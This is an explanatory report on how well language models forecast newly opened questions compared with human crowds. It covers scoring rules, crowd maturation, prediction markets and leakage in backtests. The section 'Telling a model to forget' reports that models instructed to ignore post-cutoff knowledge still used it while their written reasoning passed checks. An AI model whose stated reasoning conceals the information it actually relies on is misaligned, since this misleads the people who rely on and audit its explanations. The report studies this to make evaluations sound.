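# How well language models forecast new questions before human crowds settle

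## What is a fresh question, and how are forecasts scored?

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to specific future events, such as an election result or a court ruling, and then checking them against what happens. People do it alone, in teams and in large crowds. Researchers now also test how well it is done by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can give a probability within minutes of receiving a question, while a human crowd's forecast may take days or weeks to stabilize.

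A *fresh question* is one that has just opened, with an unknown outcome and few or no published forecasts. A *crowd aggregate* is a single probability that combines many people's forecasts. A *mature crowd* is one that has had enough people and time for its aggregate to largely settle.

Crowd aggregates come from two kinds of website. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities directly and the site combines them. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people buy and sell shares that pay out if the event happens, and the price can be read as a probability. If a share pays $1 and trades at 62 cents, the market's forecast is about 62%.

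### One question from opening to outcome

In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. The designation shut Anthropic out of government contracts, and the company went to court. Metaculus ran the question "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" This is a binary question, which means the answer can only be Yes or No.

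The resolution criteria, a set of written rules that Metaculus compares to a legal contract, determine what counts as Yes, which the question's wording alone doesn't settle. In this case, the government had used two statutes, one covering the Defense Department's purchases and one covering federal agencies generally, and the question would resolve No only if neither designation was in force on the day. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, has a question on the same dispute under which the designation must be formally vacated by May 2027 and temporary court orders don't count. A forecaster could sensibly give very different answers to the two questions.

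Markets need the same care. One Polymarket contract was on whether OpenAI would file for a stock listing by May 26, 2026. According to the rules reproduced on the market-data site Struct's *Will OpenAI file for an IPO by May 26 2026*, a confidential filing would count only if OpenAI or credible reporting confirmed it by that date. When Struct recorded the contract, it had a price but only 10 traders and $157 in trading volume, so it was still a fresh question.

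Metaculus hides the crowd aggregate for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later forecasters. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that this also stops people from earning decent scores by copying the crowd. The hidden period lasted three to seven days in one early 2025 tournament, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. The aggregate is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. With very few forecasters, one new forecast can move it a lot. In an illustration from Metaculus, two forecasters at 80% and 60% produce an aggregate of 70%, and a third at 20% lowers it to 60%.

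By March 12 the aggregate on the Anthropic question stood at 50%. A participant whom Metaculus was paying to compete published a long analysis, *Anthropic vs USG*, based on 200,000 runs of a simulation of the court battle. The first version put the chance of Yes at 14%, and the participant suspected that the crowd hadn't thought very hard. But the simulation wrongly allowed either of two courts to rule on both designations. Challenges under the second statute had to go to a separate court with a slower timetable. Correcting this raised the estimate to 43%, close to the crowd's, and the participant conceded the point.

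Forecasting stops on the closing date, and a Metaculus administrator resolves the question afterwards. This question resolved as Yes, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus' report on a 2026 tournament for forecasting bots that included the same question. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if events overturn one of its assumptions. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring bot tournament.

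The most trustworthy way to evaluate a model is to record its forecasts on open questions and wait to score them until the outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this live test the gold standard. A backtest on questions that have already resolved is faster, but it risks leakage, meaning that information from after the forecast date reaches the model.

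### Superforecasters and Pro forecasters

Two groups of skilled people serve as the usual human benchmark. One is superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The term comes from research by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, whose work, according to Metaculus, showed that pooled forecasts outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The term is also a trademark of the company Good Judgment, so *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) dropped it for its human comparison group, which came from Metaculus.

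Metaculus calls its paid experts Pro forecasters. It picks them for their accuracy over several years and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In July 2026, Metaculus reported that every Pro had forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, with a median above 900, and estimated that each had ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform. Comparing bots with Pros is therefore a much harder test than comparing them with people in general.

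### Inside a forecasting system

A language model rarely forecasts alone. A forecasting system wraps it in search tools, prompts and averaging steps. The simplest good example is the template bot that Metaculus has run since 2024, swapping in different models while keeping the prompt nearly unchanged. Metaculus has published the prompt, and the procedure goes like this:

1. The software gives the model the question, its background, the resolution criteria and the fine print.
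2. A search service, usually one called AskNews, supplies a summary of recent news.
3. The model writes down how much time remains and what the outcome would be if nothing changed.
4. It describes one way the answer could turn out No and one way it could turn out Yes.
5. It gives a probability, after a reminder in the prompt that the world mostly changes slowly.
6. The software runs the prompt five times and combines the five probabilities.

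In more elaborate systems, most of the extra work is research. According to Metaculus, the bot that won its tournament in the second quarter of 2025 wrote two reports. One took the outside view, which is the base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. The other took the inside view, which is the particulars of the case. The bot then collected five final predictions from three models.

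The Anthropic question shows why a forecaster needs both the outside view and the inside view. *Anthropic vs USG* found that two Chinese firms, Xiaomi and Luokung, had won court orders against comparable Pentagon listings after 39 and 62 days. That base rate alone suggests No, or at least a close race with the May 1 deadline. The inside view added the detail about two statutes in two courts, which moved the estimate by 29 points.

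Combining several runs helps because each run gives a somewhat different forecast, and the median is little affected by an occasional extreme one. Combining forecasts helps more when their errors are unrelated. According to Metaculus, the best open-source bot of spring 2026 included the model Grok in its ensemble partly because Grok's forecasts correlated less with those of the other models.

It is still somewhat unclear which of these parts matters most, and the answer seems to have changed. In mid-2025 Metaculus concluded that the underlying model mattered more than anything built around it, because its plain template bot, running OpenAI's o3, had come second out of 96. By spring 2026 the best template bot came only 18th out of 173. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, a Metaculus survey of bot makers, suggests this was because the surrounding system makes more of the difference once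 everyone uses a frontier model. The spring tournament also gives some firmer evidence on reasoning and search. In eight pairs of template bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, the bot that reasoned more won all eight. There was no clear winner among eleven bots that shared a model but used different search setups.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a Pro gives an event a probability of 0.80, a bot gives it 0.75, and the event happens. Both forecasts favored the correct outcome, but the Pro's was better because it gave that outcome a higher probability. A scoring rule is needed to measure how much better it was.

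The oldest common answer is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$ (1 for Yes, 0 for No), averaged over $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% to everything earns 0.25.

Metaculus builds its scores on the logarithmic score instead, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. Higher is better here, and zero is the maximum. To compare two forecasters, Metaculus takes the difference between their logarithmic scores and multiplies it by 100. For a question that resolves Yes, the bot's head-to-head score is:

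$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bot}}}{p_{\text{Pro}}}\right)$$

For a question that resolves No, the probabilities of No take their place. The example then works out as follows, with the opposite outcome alongside:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pro's Brier score (0.80) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Bot's Brier score (0.75) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Bot's head-to-head score | −6.5 | +22.3 |

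The right-hand column shows why small samples can mislead. If the true chance were 80%, exactly as the Pro forecast, the bot would lose only about 0.7 points per question on average (0.8 × −6.45 + 0.2 × 22.31), but its score on each question would be either −6.5 or +22.3. It would take roughly a thousand independent questions like this one for the average gap to be two standard errors from zero. Metaculus's Pros answered 99 scorable questions in spring 2026, so a tournament of that size can detect only larger differences.

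Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best average result by reporting an honest belief. Metaculus gives an example of a rule that looks sensible but rewards exaggeration, in which the score is the probability placed on the correct answer. Under that rule, someone forecasting whether a die will land on six would average 0.72 by saying 17%, about the true chance, and 0.80 by saying 5%.

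The two scores differ on confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.980. At 99.9% it is 0.998, which is hardly worse, but the logarithmic score drops from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-thousand chance matters.

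Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value:

$$P(o = 1 \mid p = x) = x$$

Calibration is worth having, but it's a poor way to rank forecasters. Suppose half of a set of questions resolve Yes. Someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, but gives you no help in telling which questions will resolve Yes. Someone who says 90% for every event that happens and 10% for every one that doesn't is badly calibrated, because the 90% events always happen, yet has a better Brier score of 0.01. Paleka and colleagues also object that calibration can penalise useful forecasting.

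### Why scores on different questions don't compare

Take a forecaster who knows only the base rate $b$, the share of similar questions that resolve Yes. If this person answers $p$, the expected Brier score is:

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = (p-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for forecasting anything other than $b$, and it is zero when $p = b$. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. It is 0.25 on questions with a 50% base rate and 0.0475 on questions with a 5% base rate, so always forecasting the base rate scores more than five times better on the second set, with no more insight into any particular case. A bot that scores 0.05 on the rare events has therefore done slightly worse than a constant forecast of 5%, while a bot that scores 0.20 on the even-odds questions must have some information beyond the base rate.

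The mix of questions can change scores enough to matter in practice. In Metaculus's mid-2025 tournament, 20% of the binary questions resolved Yes, compared with 33% in spring 2026. A forecaster who knew only those shares and forecast them on every question would have seen their Brier score worsen from 0.16 to 0.22 entirely because the questions changed. In late 2024, the average score of Metaculus's bots against a fixed 50% baseline also fell from one quarter to the next. Metaculus believed the bots had become more skilled, and attributed the drop to its decision to ask more uncertain questions.

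The straightforward remedy is to have everyone answer the same questions and look only at the differences, as the head-to-head score does. When the questions differ, scores can be adjusted statistically instead, and Epoch AI notes that the public benchmark ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty. But Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that ForecastBench's superforecaster baseline is two years old and that today's models face completely different questions.

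Forecasts also need to be compared at the same moment, because a forecaster who answers a week later has read another week of news. Metaculus's ordinary scores average over a question's whole lifetime, so a *same-moment comparison* needs a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. In spring 2026 Metaculus gave its Pros three days per question and let the bots forecast during the final hour and a half, then scored both at the close. Both sides could therefore draw on the same public news, though the Pros had longer to think and could read each other's forecasts and comments.

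## How does a human crowd's forecast improve after a question opens?

A crowd's forecast improves after a question opens for two reasons. News arrives and the deadline nears, which helps any forecaster, human or machine. More people also join, offset one another's mistakes and update their forecasts, and this second part is the crowd's own contribution. Suppose a question asks whether a parliament will pass a bill by June 30. On June 29, with no vote scheduled, one person with the parliamentary calendar can safely answer 2% without relying on the hundred people who forecast in May.

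Data from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, allow a rough separation of the two. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, collected 441 yes-or-no questions with 96,664 forecasts, about three per question per day. They split each question's life into quarters and measured the share of days on which the crowd favored the answer that turned out to be right. They did this first with only the forecasts made that day, and then with each person's latest forecast from the previous ten days. On the questions they held back for testing, adding up the forecasters' probabilities gave these results:

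| Part of the question's life | That day's forecasts only | Forecasts from the last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Second quarter | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| Third quarter | 74.2% | 78.5% |
| Last quarter | 83.6% | 88.2% |

In the middle column the number of forecasts per day stays roughly constant, so the 16-point rise probably comes mostly from news and the approaching deadline. Across each row the date is fixed and the crowd grows, which adds only three to five points. The effects of time and crowd size aren't fully separated, because late forecasters could read what earlier ones had written. The measure is also crude, since it counts a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%.

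By this count, the crowd barely improved during the first half of the time a question was open, although the accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 69% to 74%. Half of the questions stayed open for 59 days or more, so a crowd may still be far from its final accuracy after a month.

Metaculus's community forecast improves by a similar amount overall. Its Brier score was 0.126 averaged over the time questions were open and 0.092 at resolution, according to *exploring metaculus community predictions* and the discussion beneath it, which used data up to March 2023.

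The crowd's improvement over time shows up reliably only in comparisons of early and late forecasts on the same question. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analyzed about 48,000 recorded values of the Metaculus community forecast. Later values on the same question were generally more accurate, but how long a question ran had almost no correlation with how accurate its forecasts were. A likely reason is that some long-range questions are easy.

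### How many forecasters are enough?

Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose each forecaster's error averages out to zero over many questions, with a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of $\rho$. The mean squared error of an average of $N$ forecasters is then:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

The error that forecasters share, $\rho\sigma^2$, remains however large the crowd is. A thousand forecasters who have all read the same misleading article will be misled together. The rest of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so averaging two forecasters removes half of it, ten remove 90% and a hundred remove 99%. In this simple model, forecasters after the tenth add little, whatever the correlation.

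To test the effect of crowd size on real forecasts, you have to compare crowds of different sizes at the same point in time. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) did this in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, using data from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They drew 250 random crowds of each size, from 5 people to 75, and scored the forecasts each crowd held 30 days before the question resolved. Larger crowds of untrained forecasters did better, but the improvement was fairly small and came mostly from canceling noise.

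They also found that taking a plain average of untrained people's probabilities reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07, but that averaging also worsened the score by about 0.02. Some of that loss arises because probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. If the right answer is 95%, people can err much further downward than upward, so the average ends up too close to 50%.

Metaculus data show what happens in practice as people arrive. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* took questions lasting under a year and looked only at the first quarter of each one's life, to limit the effect of news. It then followed the community forecast on the same questions as the number of forecasters grew:

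| Forecasters so far | Brier score, 163 questions that drew 32–90 people | Brier score, 30 questions that drew more than 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 | |
| 4 | 0.232 | |
| 8 | 0.197 | 0.198 |
| 16 | 0.193 | 0.178 |
| 32 | 0.179 | 0.193 |
| 64 | | 0.180 |
| 90 | | 0.173 |

With two forecasters, the crowd did hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. About two thirds of the improvement between 2 and 32 forecasters came by the eighth forecaster. The formula above predicts 80%, and the difference might reflect news that arrived while later forecasters were joining, or noise in a small sample. One question reached 16 forecasters within a day of opening and took four more days to reach 32.

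The gains from adding forecasters flatten at around ten. Charles Dillon, who did the analysis for Rethink Priorities, concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30. Comparisons between questions are too noisy to refine this much. Dillon estimated that each doubling of the crowd lowers the Brier score by 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval running from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002. The 2023 analysis of Metaculus found a correlation of only −0.08 between the number of forecasters and the Brier score over 1,374 questions.

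Dillon found little sign that the curve flattens because later forecasters copy the median they see on the page. Copying would bunch the forecasts together as people joined, but the middle half spanned about 22 percentage points with four forecasters and 21 with 32. The median was also still moving, by an average of 7 points between the 16th forecaster and the 32nd. A crowd can therefore be close to its best average accuracy for that date well before its forecast on any particular question has settled.

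The figure of ten applies to forecasters who know roughly the same things. Satopää and colleagues argue that this is usual far from resolution, when there is little specific evidence to find. Closer to resolution, more news comes out, attentive forecasters find facts that others have missed, and a method that can combine those facts gains more from a large crowd. The two causes of improvement are therefore not fully independent, because news gives some forecasters information that others lack.

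### Giving more weight to recent and skilled forecasters

A plain average gives a forecast from three weeks ago the same weight as one from this morning. Dropping the older forecasts makes the average more current, but may leave very few if the question opened recently. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) treats this as a trade-off between using recent forecasts and keeping the crowd large enough.

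*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes how one project combined its forecasts. The software averaged only the most recent 30% of forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and to people who updated often. It then moved the average away from 50%, a step called *extremizing*.

Extremizing is useful because averaging forecasts doesn't combine the evidence behind them. If several people each have a different piece of evidence for Yes, and each piece alone justifies 70%, then all the pieces together justify more than 70%, but the average is still 70%. Satopää and colleagues extremize by converting the forecasts to points on a normal distribution, averaging them, and rescaling the result by a factor learned from past questions. With a factor of 1.5, for example, 70% becomes about 78%.

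Weighting forecasters by skill suits new questions because the track records it needs come from earlier ones, but how much it helps varies a lot. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) describes a second aggregate, published by Metaculus, that gives more weight to historically accurate forecasters. Across all questions in the analysis, this aggregate scored 0.120, barely different from the ordinary community forecast's 0.126. On the few dozen resolved questions about AI, the difference was larger, at 0.168 against 0.237.

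### Markets, polls and thin trading

A prediction market weights forecasts by money. Traders who think a price is too low can raise it by buying, and those who are usually right end up with more to bet. In theory, this should make a market more accurate than any survey. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran the first large experiment to test this. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons, either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities in a "prediction poll", alone or in teams.

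The market beat the simple average of the polls in both seasons. But once the researchers weighted the team forecasts by recency and past accuracy and then recalibrated them, the teams beat the market. Their advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, the period most relevant to this report. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov wrote that the overall reduction in error was 10–20% and that about twenty questions were enough to start identifying the better forecasters. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison excluded superforecasters, so the result doesn't depend on them.

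Atanasov also conceded that the experiment had hundreds of traders rather than thousands, and that large real-money stakes might have helped the market. These reservations are fair for a US presidential election contract but matter less for the typical market today, which is tiny. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examined 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets and found a median lifetime trading volume of $3,542. Nearly a third never reached $1,000, while the top 1% of markets had 62% of all the volume.

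A market price is less reliable when few people trade. The last trade may be days old, so the price doesn't reflect this morning's news. A single order can move the price a long way. Someone with good information has little reason to trade if there are only a few dollars to win. In the 2024 US elections, the exchange Kalshi was more accurate than poll-based models in every battleground state, but its markets on individual House districts did worse. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes this to low volume in those markets, which had run for only six days.

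The amount of trading doesn't reliably indicate whether a market is mature. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found no relationship between the number of trades and the Brier score across 1,019 markets, after accounting for several other features of the trading. Prices in every category converged on the outcome before resolution, though at different speeds. The paper suggests that some niche markets converge because well-informed specialists do most of the trading.

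Even busy markets have a bias that depends on how far away the outcome is. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 292 million trades on 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts to fit the following relationship between a price $p$ and how often the event happened:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{1-P(\text{Yes})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $a$ is zero, a slope $b$ of 1 means that prices match frequencies, and a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before resolution and 1.32 more than a month out. At that longer range, a 70-cent contract corresponded to a true chance of about 75%. Political contracts were further off, with a slope of 1.83 between a week and a month out. If $a$ is zero, a 70-cent price would then imply a chance of roughly 82%. Sports prices were nearly right in the last week.

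Le measured time *to resolution*, not time *since opening*. A contract a month from resolution might be a day old or a year old. The bias is therefore evidence that prices for distant events are too close to 50%, and waiting for more traders may not remove it.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Take a question whose event ends up happening. When the question opens, a model gives 0.70 and the crowd stands at 0.60. Three weeks later the crowd has moved to 0.90. The Brier scores are 0.09 for the model, 0.16 for the young crowd and 0.01 for the mature one. There are three ways to compare the model with people, and they lead to three different headlines:

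| Comparison | Model's score | Crowd's score | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at opening against crowd at opening | 0.09 | 0.16 | The model is better |
| Model at opening against the crowd three weeks later | 0.09 | 0.01 | The crowd is much better |
| Model that sees the crowd's 0.90 and repeats it, against that crowd | 0.01 | 0.01 | They are equally good |

Only the first comparison measures relative forecasting skill, because it compares forecasts made at the same time. But one question isn't enough to show which forecaster is better. If the true chance at opening was 65%, the model and the crowd were each five points off, and the model scored better only by luck.

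The second comparison mixes skill with three weeks of news. Perhaps a court set a hearing date in the second week, and anybody who read about it would have moved to 0.90. To separate the two, you can run the model again after three weeks without showing it the crowd's forecast. If it now gives 0.92, it scores 0.006, and the crowd's apparent advantage came from later information. If it gives 0.75, it scores 0.063, and the crowd made better use of the news on this question. The original comparison is still useful to someone deciding whether to act on the model's forecast today or wait for the crowd's, because the total improvement matters to them whatever its source.

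In the third comparison, the model may have contributed nothing. A program that copies the current market price will tie with the market on every question, and it would look like an excellent forecaster next to anyone who answered at opening. A model with web search can do the same without anyone intending it, if it finds a market price in a news article. Showing a model the crowd's forecast is reasonable if the goal is the best possible forecast, but the test should then be whether the model and crowd together beat the crowd alone.

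Even the first comparison depends on how many people were in the crowd at opening. Beating the median of two Metaculus users, which scored 0.236, is much easier than beating the median of 32, which scored 0.179. A fair report of a model's early advantage should therefore give both the time and the number of people who had forecast by then. To find out whether people could have matched the model that early, researchers have to recruit ten or more to answer straight away, since a public question may not attract that many for days.

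## How can a model see the answer when it is tested on past events?

Live tests of forecasting take a long time. If the question is whether a ceasefire will last until next June, nobody can score the answer before then, and a developer who changes the prompt or switches to a newer model has to wait again. A backtest avoids the wait by asking about events that have already happened, while trying to give the system only what people knew on a chosen past date. Forecasting sites archive thousands of resolved questions, so the score can be ready the same day.

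Leakage can come from the model's training data, the web pages it finds, or the way the tester chose the questions. Leakage is hard to notice because a model that remembers an election result may give the same 90% answer as a model that predicted it well.

### Outcomes in the training data

Developers usually publish a *knowledge cutoff* for a language model, the date when its training data supposedly ends. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model tested only on later events may still have seen the outcomes, because developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may also cover only the first stage of training, on a huge body of text, and not the later stage that teaches the model how to respond to people. For example, the main training text of Meta's Llama 2 ends in September 2022, but its later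 training data runs to July 2023, as Sarkar and Vafa note in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024).

Paleka and colleagues give an example from the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it gave the correct date, November 15, and the correct occasion, a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was announced only on November 8, after the stated cutoff. The example isn't conclusive, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues concede in a footnote that the model could have guessed the date.

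Text that a company adds to a model's prompt can also reveal answers. One version of Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a knowledge cutoff of November 2024, but its standing instructions reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025.

A correct answer about the past doesn't show whether the model remembered it or worked it out. Sarkar and Vafa's solution was to ask for things that nobody could have worked out. They divide an outcome $Y$ into two parts:

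$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the best prediction anyone could make from the information available at the time, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever that information can't predict. A model that has only this information can't do better than chance on $\varepsilon$. Suppose its predictions $\hat{\mu}$ nevertheless correlate with $\varepsilon$ over many cases:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{\mu}, \varepsilon) \neq 0$$

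The model must then be using later information, which Sarkar and Vafa call *lookahead bias*.

The researchers first looked for words that the model could only have learned from later text. They gave Llama 2 the opening remarks from 1,000 earnings calls, in which companies present results to investors. The calls were from September to November 2019, and the researchers asked the model to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available by the time of the call. In 6.8% of the answers, the model mentioned "COVID-19", a name that didn't exist yet. A less obvious sign was that "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of these answers, but in only 2.2% when the researchers used calls from 2018 and asked about 2019.

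They then tested the model on very close elections, which political scientists often treat as coin tosses. Llama 2 read short biographies of the two main candidates in US House races between 2014 and 2022 and named the likelier winner. In races won by 0.5% to 2%, it picked the winner 70–80% of the time. Some of this accuracy might have come from the biographies, which the researchers downloaded after the elections and which could have mentioned later offices. In that case, the answer would have leaked through the prompt rather than through training.

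A test like this can prove that a model leaks, but it can't rule out leakage. A model that never mentions COVID-19 may still give slightly higher odds to supply problems in 2020, which would look like good judgment.

Removing names and dates from a question doesn't reliably stop a model from recognizing the company or the year. After Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from excerpts of 100 earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified the company 70% of the time, and 61% of the time when they also removed product names. When they removed dates from another set of calls, GPT-4's guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual years.

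The simplest remedy is to test the model on later questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest starting the test questions a few months after the model's stated training cutoff, or using only questions that resolve after its release, since most developers don't change a model's weights after releasing it. But developers now train on more recent text and replace their models sooner, so fewer questions qualify, and most of those are about the near future.

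Sarkar and Vafa recommend using models trained only on text from before the test period. One example is StoriesLM, a family of models trained on American newspapers from the first half of the twentieth century, each with one more year of text than the last. Such models are much smaller than commercial ones. The choice of old text also matters, because a model trained only on articles about companies that still exist today will overestimate small companies' prospects, even if every article predates the test.

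### Telling a model to forget

It would be much easier to tell a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. If this worked, researchers could use old questions with any model. Sarkar and Vafa's instruction helped a little, reducing the share of answers that mentioned COVID-19 from 12.2% to 6.8%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such instructions work for forecasting in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*.

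Researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the nine cutoffs, so the answers could have been in any of the models' training data. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff. Without special instructions, the models had much better Brier scores on the older questions. The researchers then told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which closed 48% of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models memorize them better.

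Reading a model's explanations doesn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and used another model to check the reasoning for information from after the date. More than 98% of the explanations passed, but the gap remained. It was larger for the three models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the other six (0.067).

Some violations were obvious. One question asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the new membership, which it wasn't supposed to know. A similar question asked about an event after the model's cutoff, whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025. The model estimated 67% from the average rate of signings, but the answer was No.

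Comparing old questions with new ones has a weakness, because the newer ones should be harder anyway. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would be forecasting at most about fifteen months ahead on the older questions and two years or more on the newer ones. Li and colleagues checked the difficulty using Metaculus users' forecasts from each question's first two weeks, which scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one. But those users forecast from the day each question opened, not from January 2023, so the check only partly addresses this weakness.

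Two models that answered the same questions provide better evidence. GPT-5.1 has a cutoff of September 2024. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so these dates are approximate. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that postdated both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions is therefore hard to explain by greater skill. This is only one pair of models, but using the same questions for both avoids the problem of unequal difficulty.

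### Effects on model rankings

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found that remembered outcomes help some models more than others, which means a backtest may not show which model is best. Douven asked 15 models about resolved questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and didn't let them search the web. Eleven had cutoffs late enough to have seen some of the outcomes, and all eleven were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those questions than on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, favored the right answer on 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and on 44% of the later ones.

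Douven then ranked the models again on 94 clean questions, which had resolved after every model's cutoff. Some of the positions changed a great deal:

| Model | Rank on the original 208 questions | Rank on the 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 14 | 6 |

Across all 15 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.532, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Douven cautions that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

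The comparison between groups of models is more reliable. Douven averaged the forecasts of ten models that run on company servers and, separately, of five small models that run on an ordinary computer. The small models' Brier score was 35.8% worse than the other group's on the original questions but only 8.9% worse on the clean ones. To check that the gap hadn't shrunk only because the newly added questions were different, Douven also looked at just the 48 clean questions from the original set, where the gap was 13.4%.

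Douven concludes that much of the larger models' apparent lead came from knowing outcomes. That is probably right, but knowing more about the weeks before an event also helps, and is legitimate. On the clean questions, both groups scored worse (0.312 and 0.340) than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The result is good evidence that the original ranking was misleading, but we can't infer much from it about how the same models would compare if they could read the news.

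### Later information in search results

Most forecasting systems read the news, so a backtest has to recreate what a web search would have found on the chosen date. The usual method is a date filter, such as Google's option to show only pages from before a certain day. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues note in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) that several well-known studies from 2024 relied on such filters or on the publication dates shown on pages.

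The trouble is that an old page can contain new information. El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

- **Updates.** A question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A filtered search returned a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023.
- **Sidebars.** For the same question, the search returned an article from 2016. The article itself was harmless, but a list of related stories next to it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
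- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as the date of its last update also reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and didn't mention a war. This is a strong hint for a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

To find out how common such leaks are, the researchers took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched for information on each one with Google, setting the filter to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and then repeated the exercise with DuckDuckGo. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b graded each page on a scale from 0, for nothing relevant from after the date, to 4, for a page that directly reveals the answer. These were the results:

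| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the date | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives a strong hint or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Leaks were more common for older questions, whose pages have had more time to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

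The figures for whole questions could be somewhat too high, because one wrongly graded page out of a hundred is enough to count a question as leaked. On a sample of 134 pages, the model gave the same grade as human reviewers 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighboring grades.

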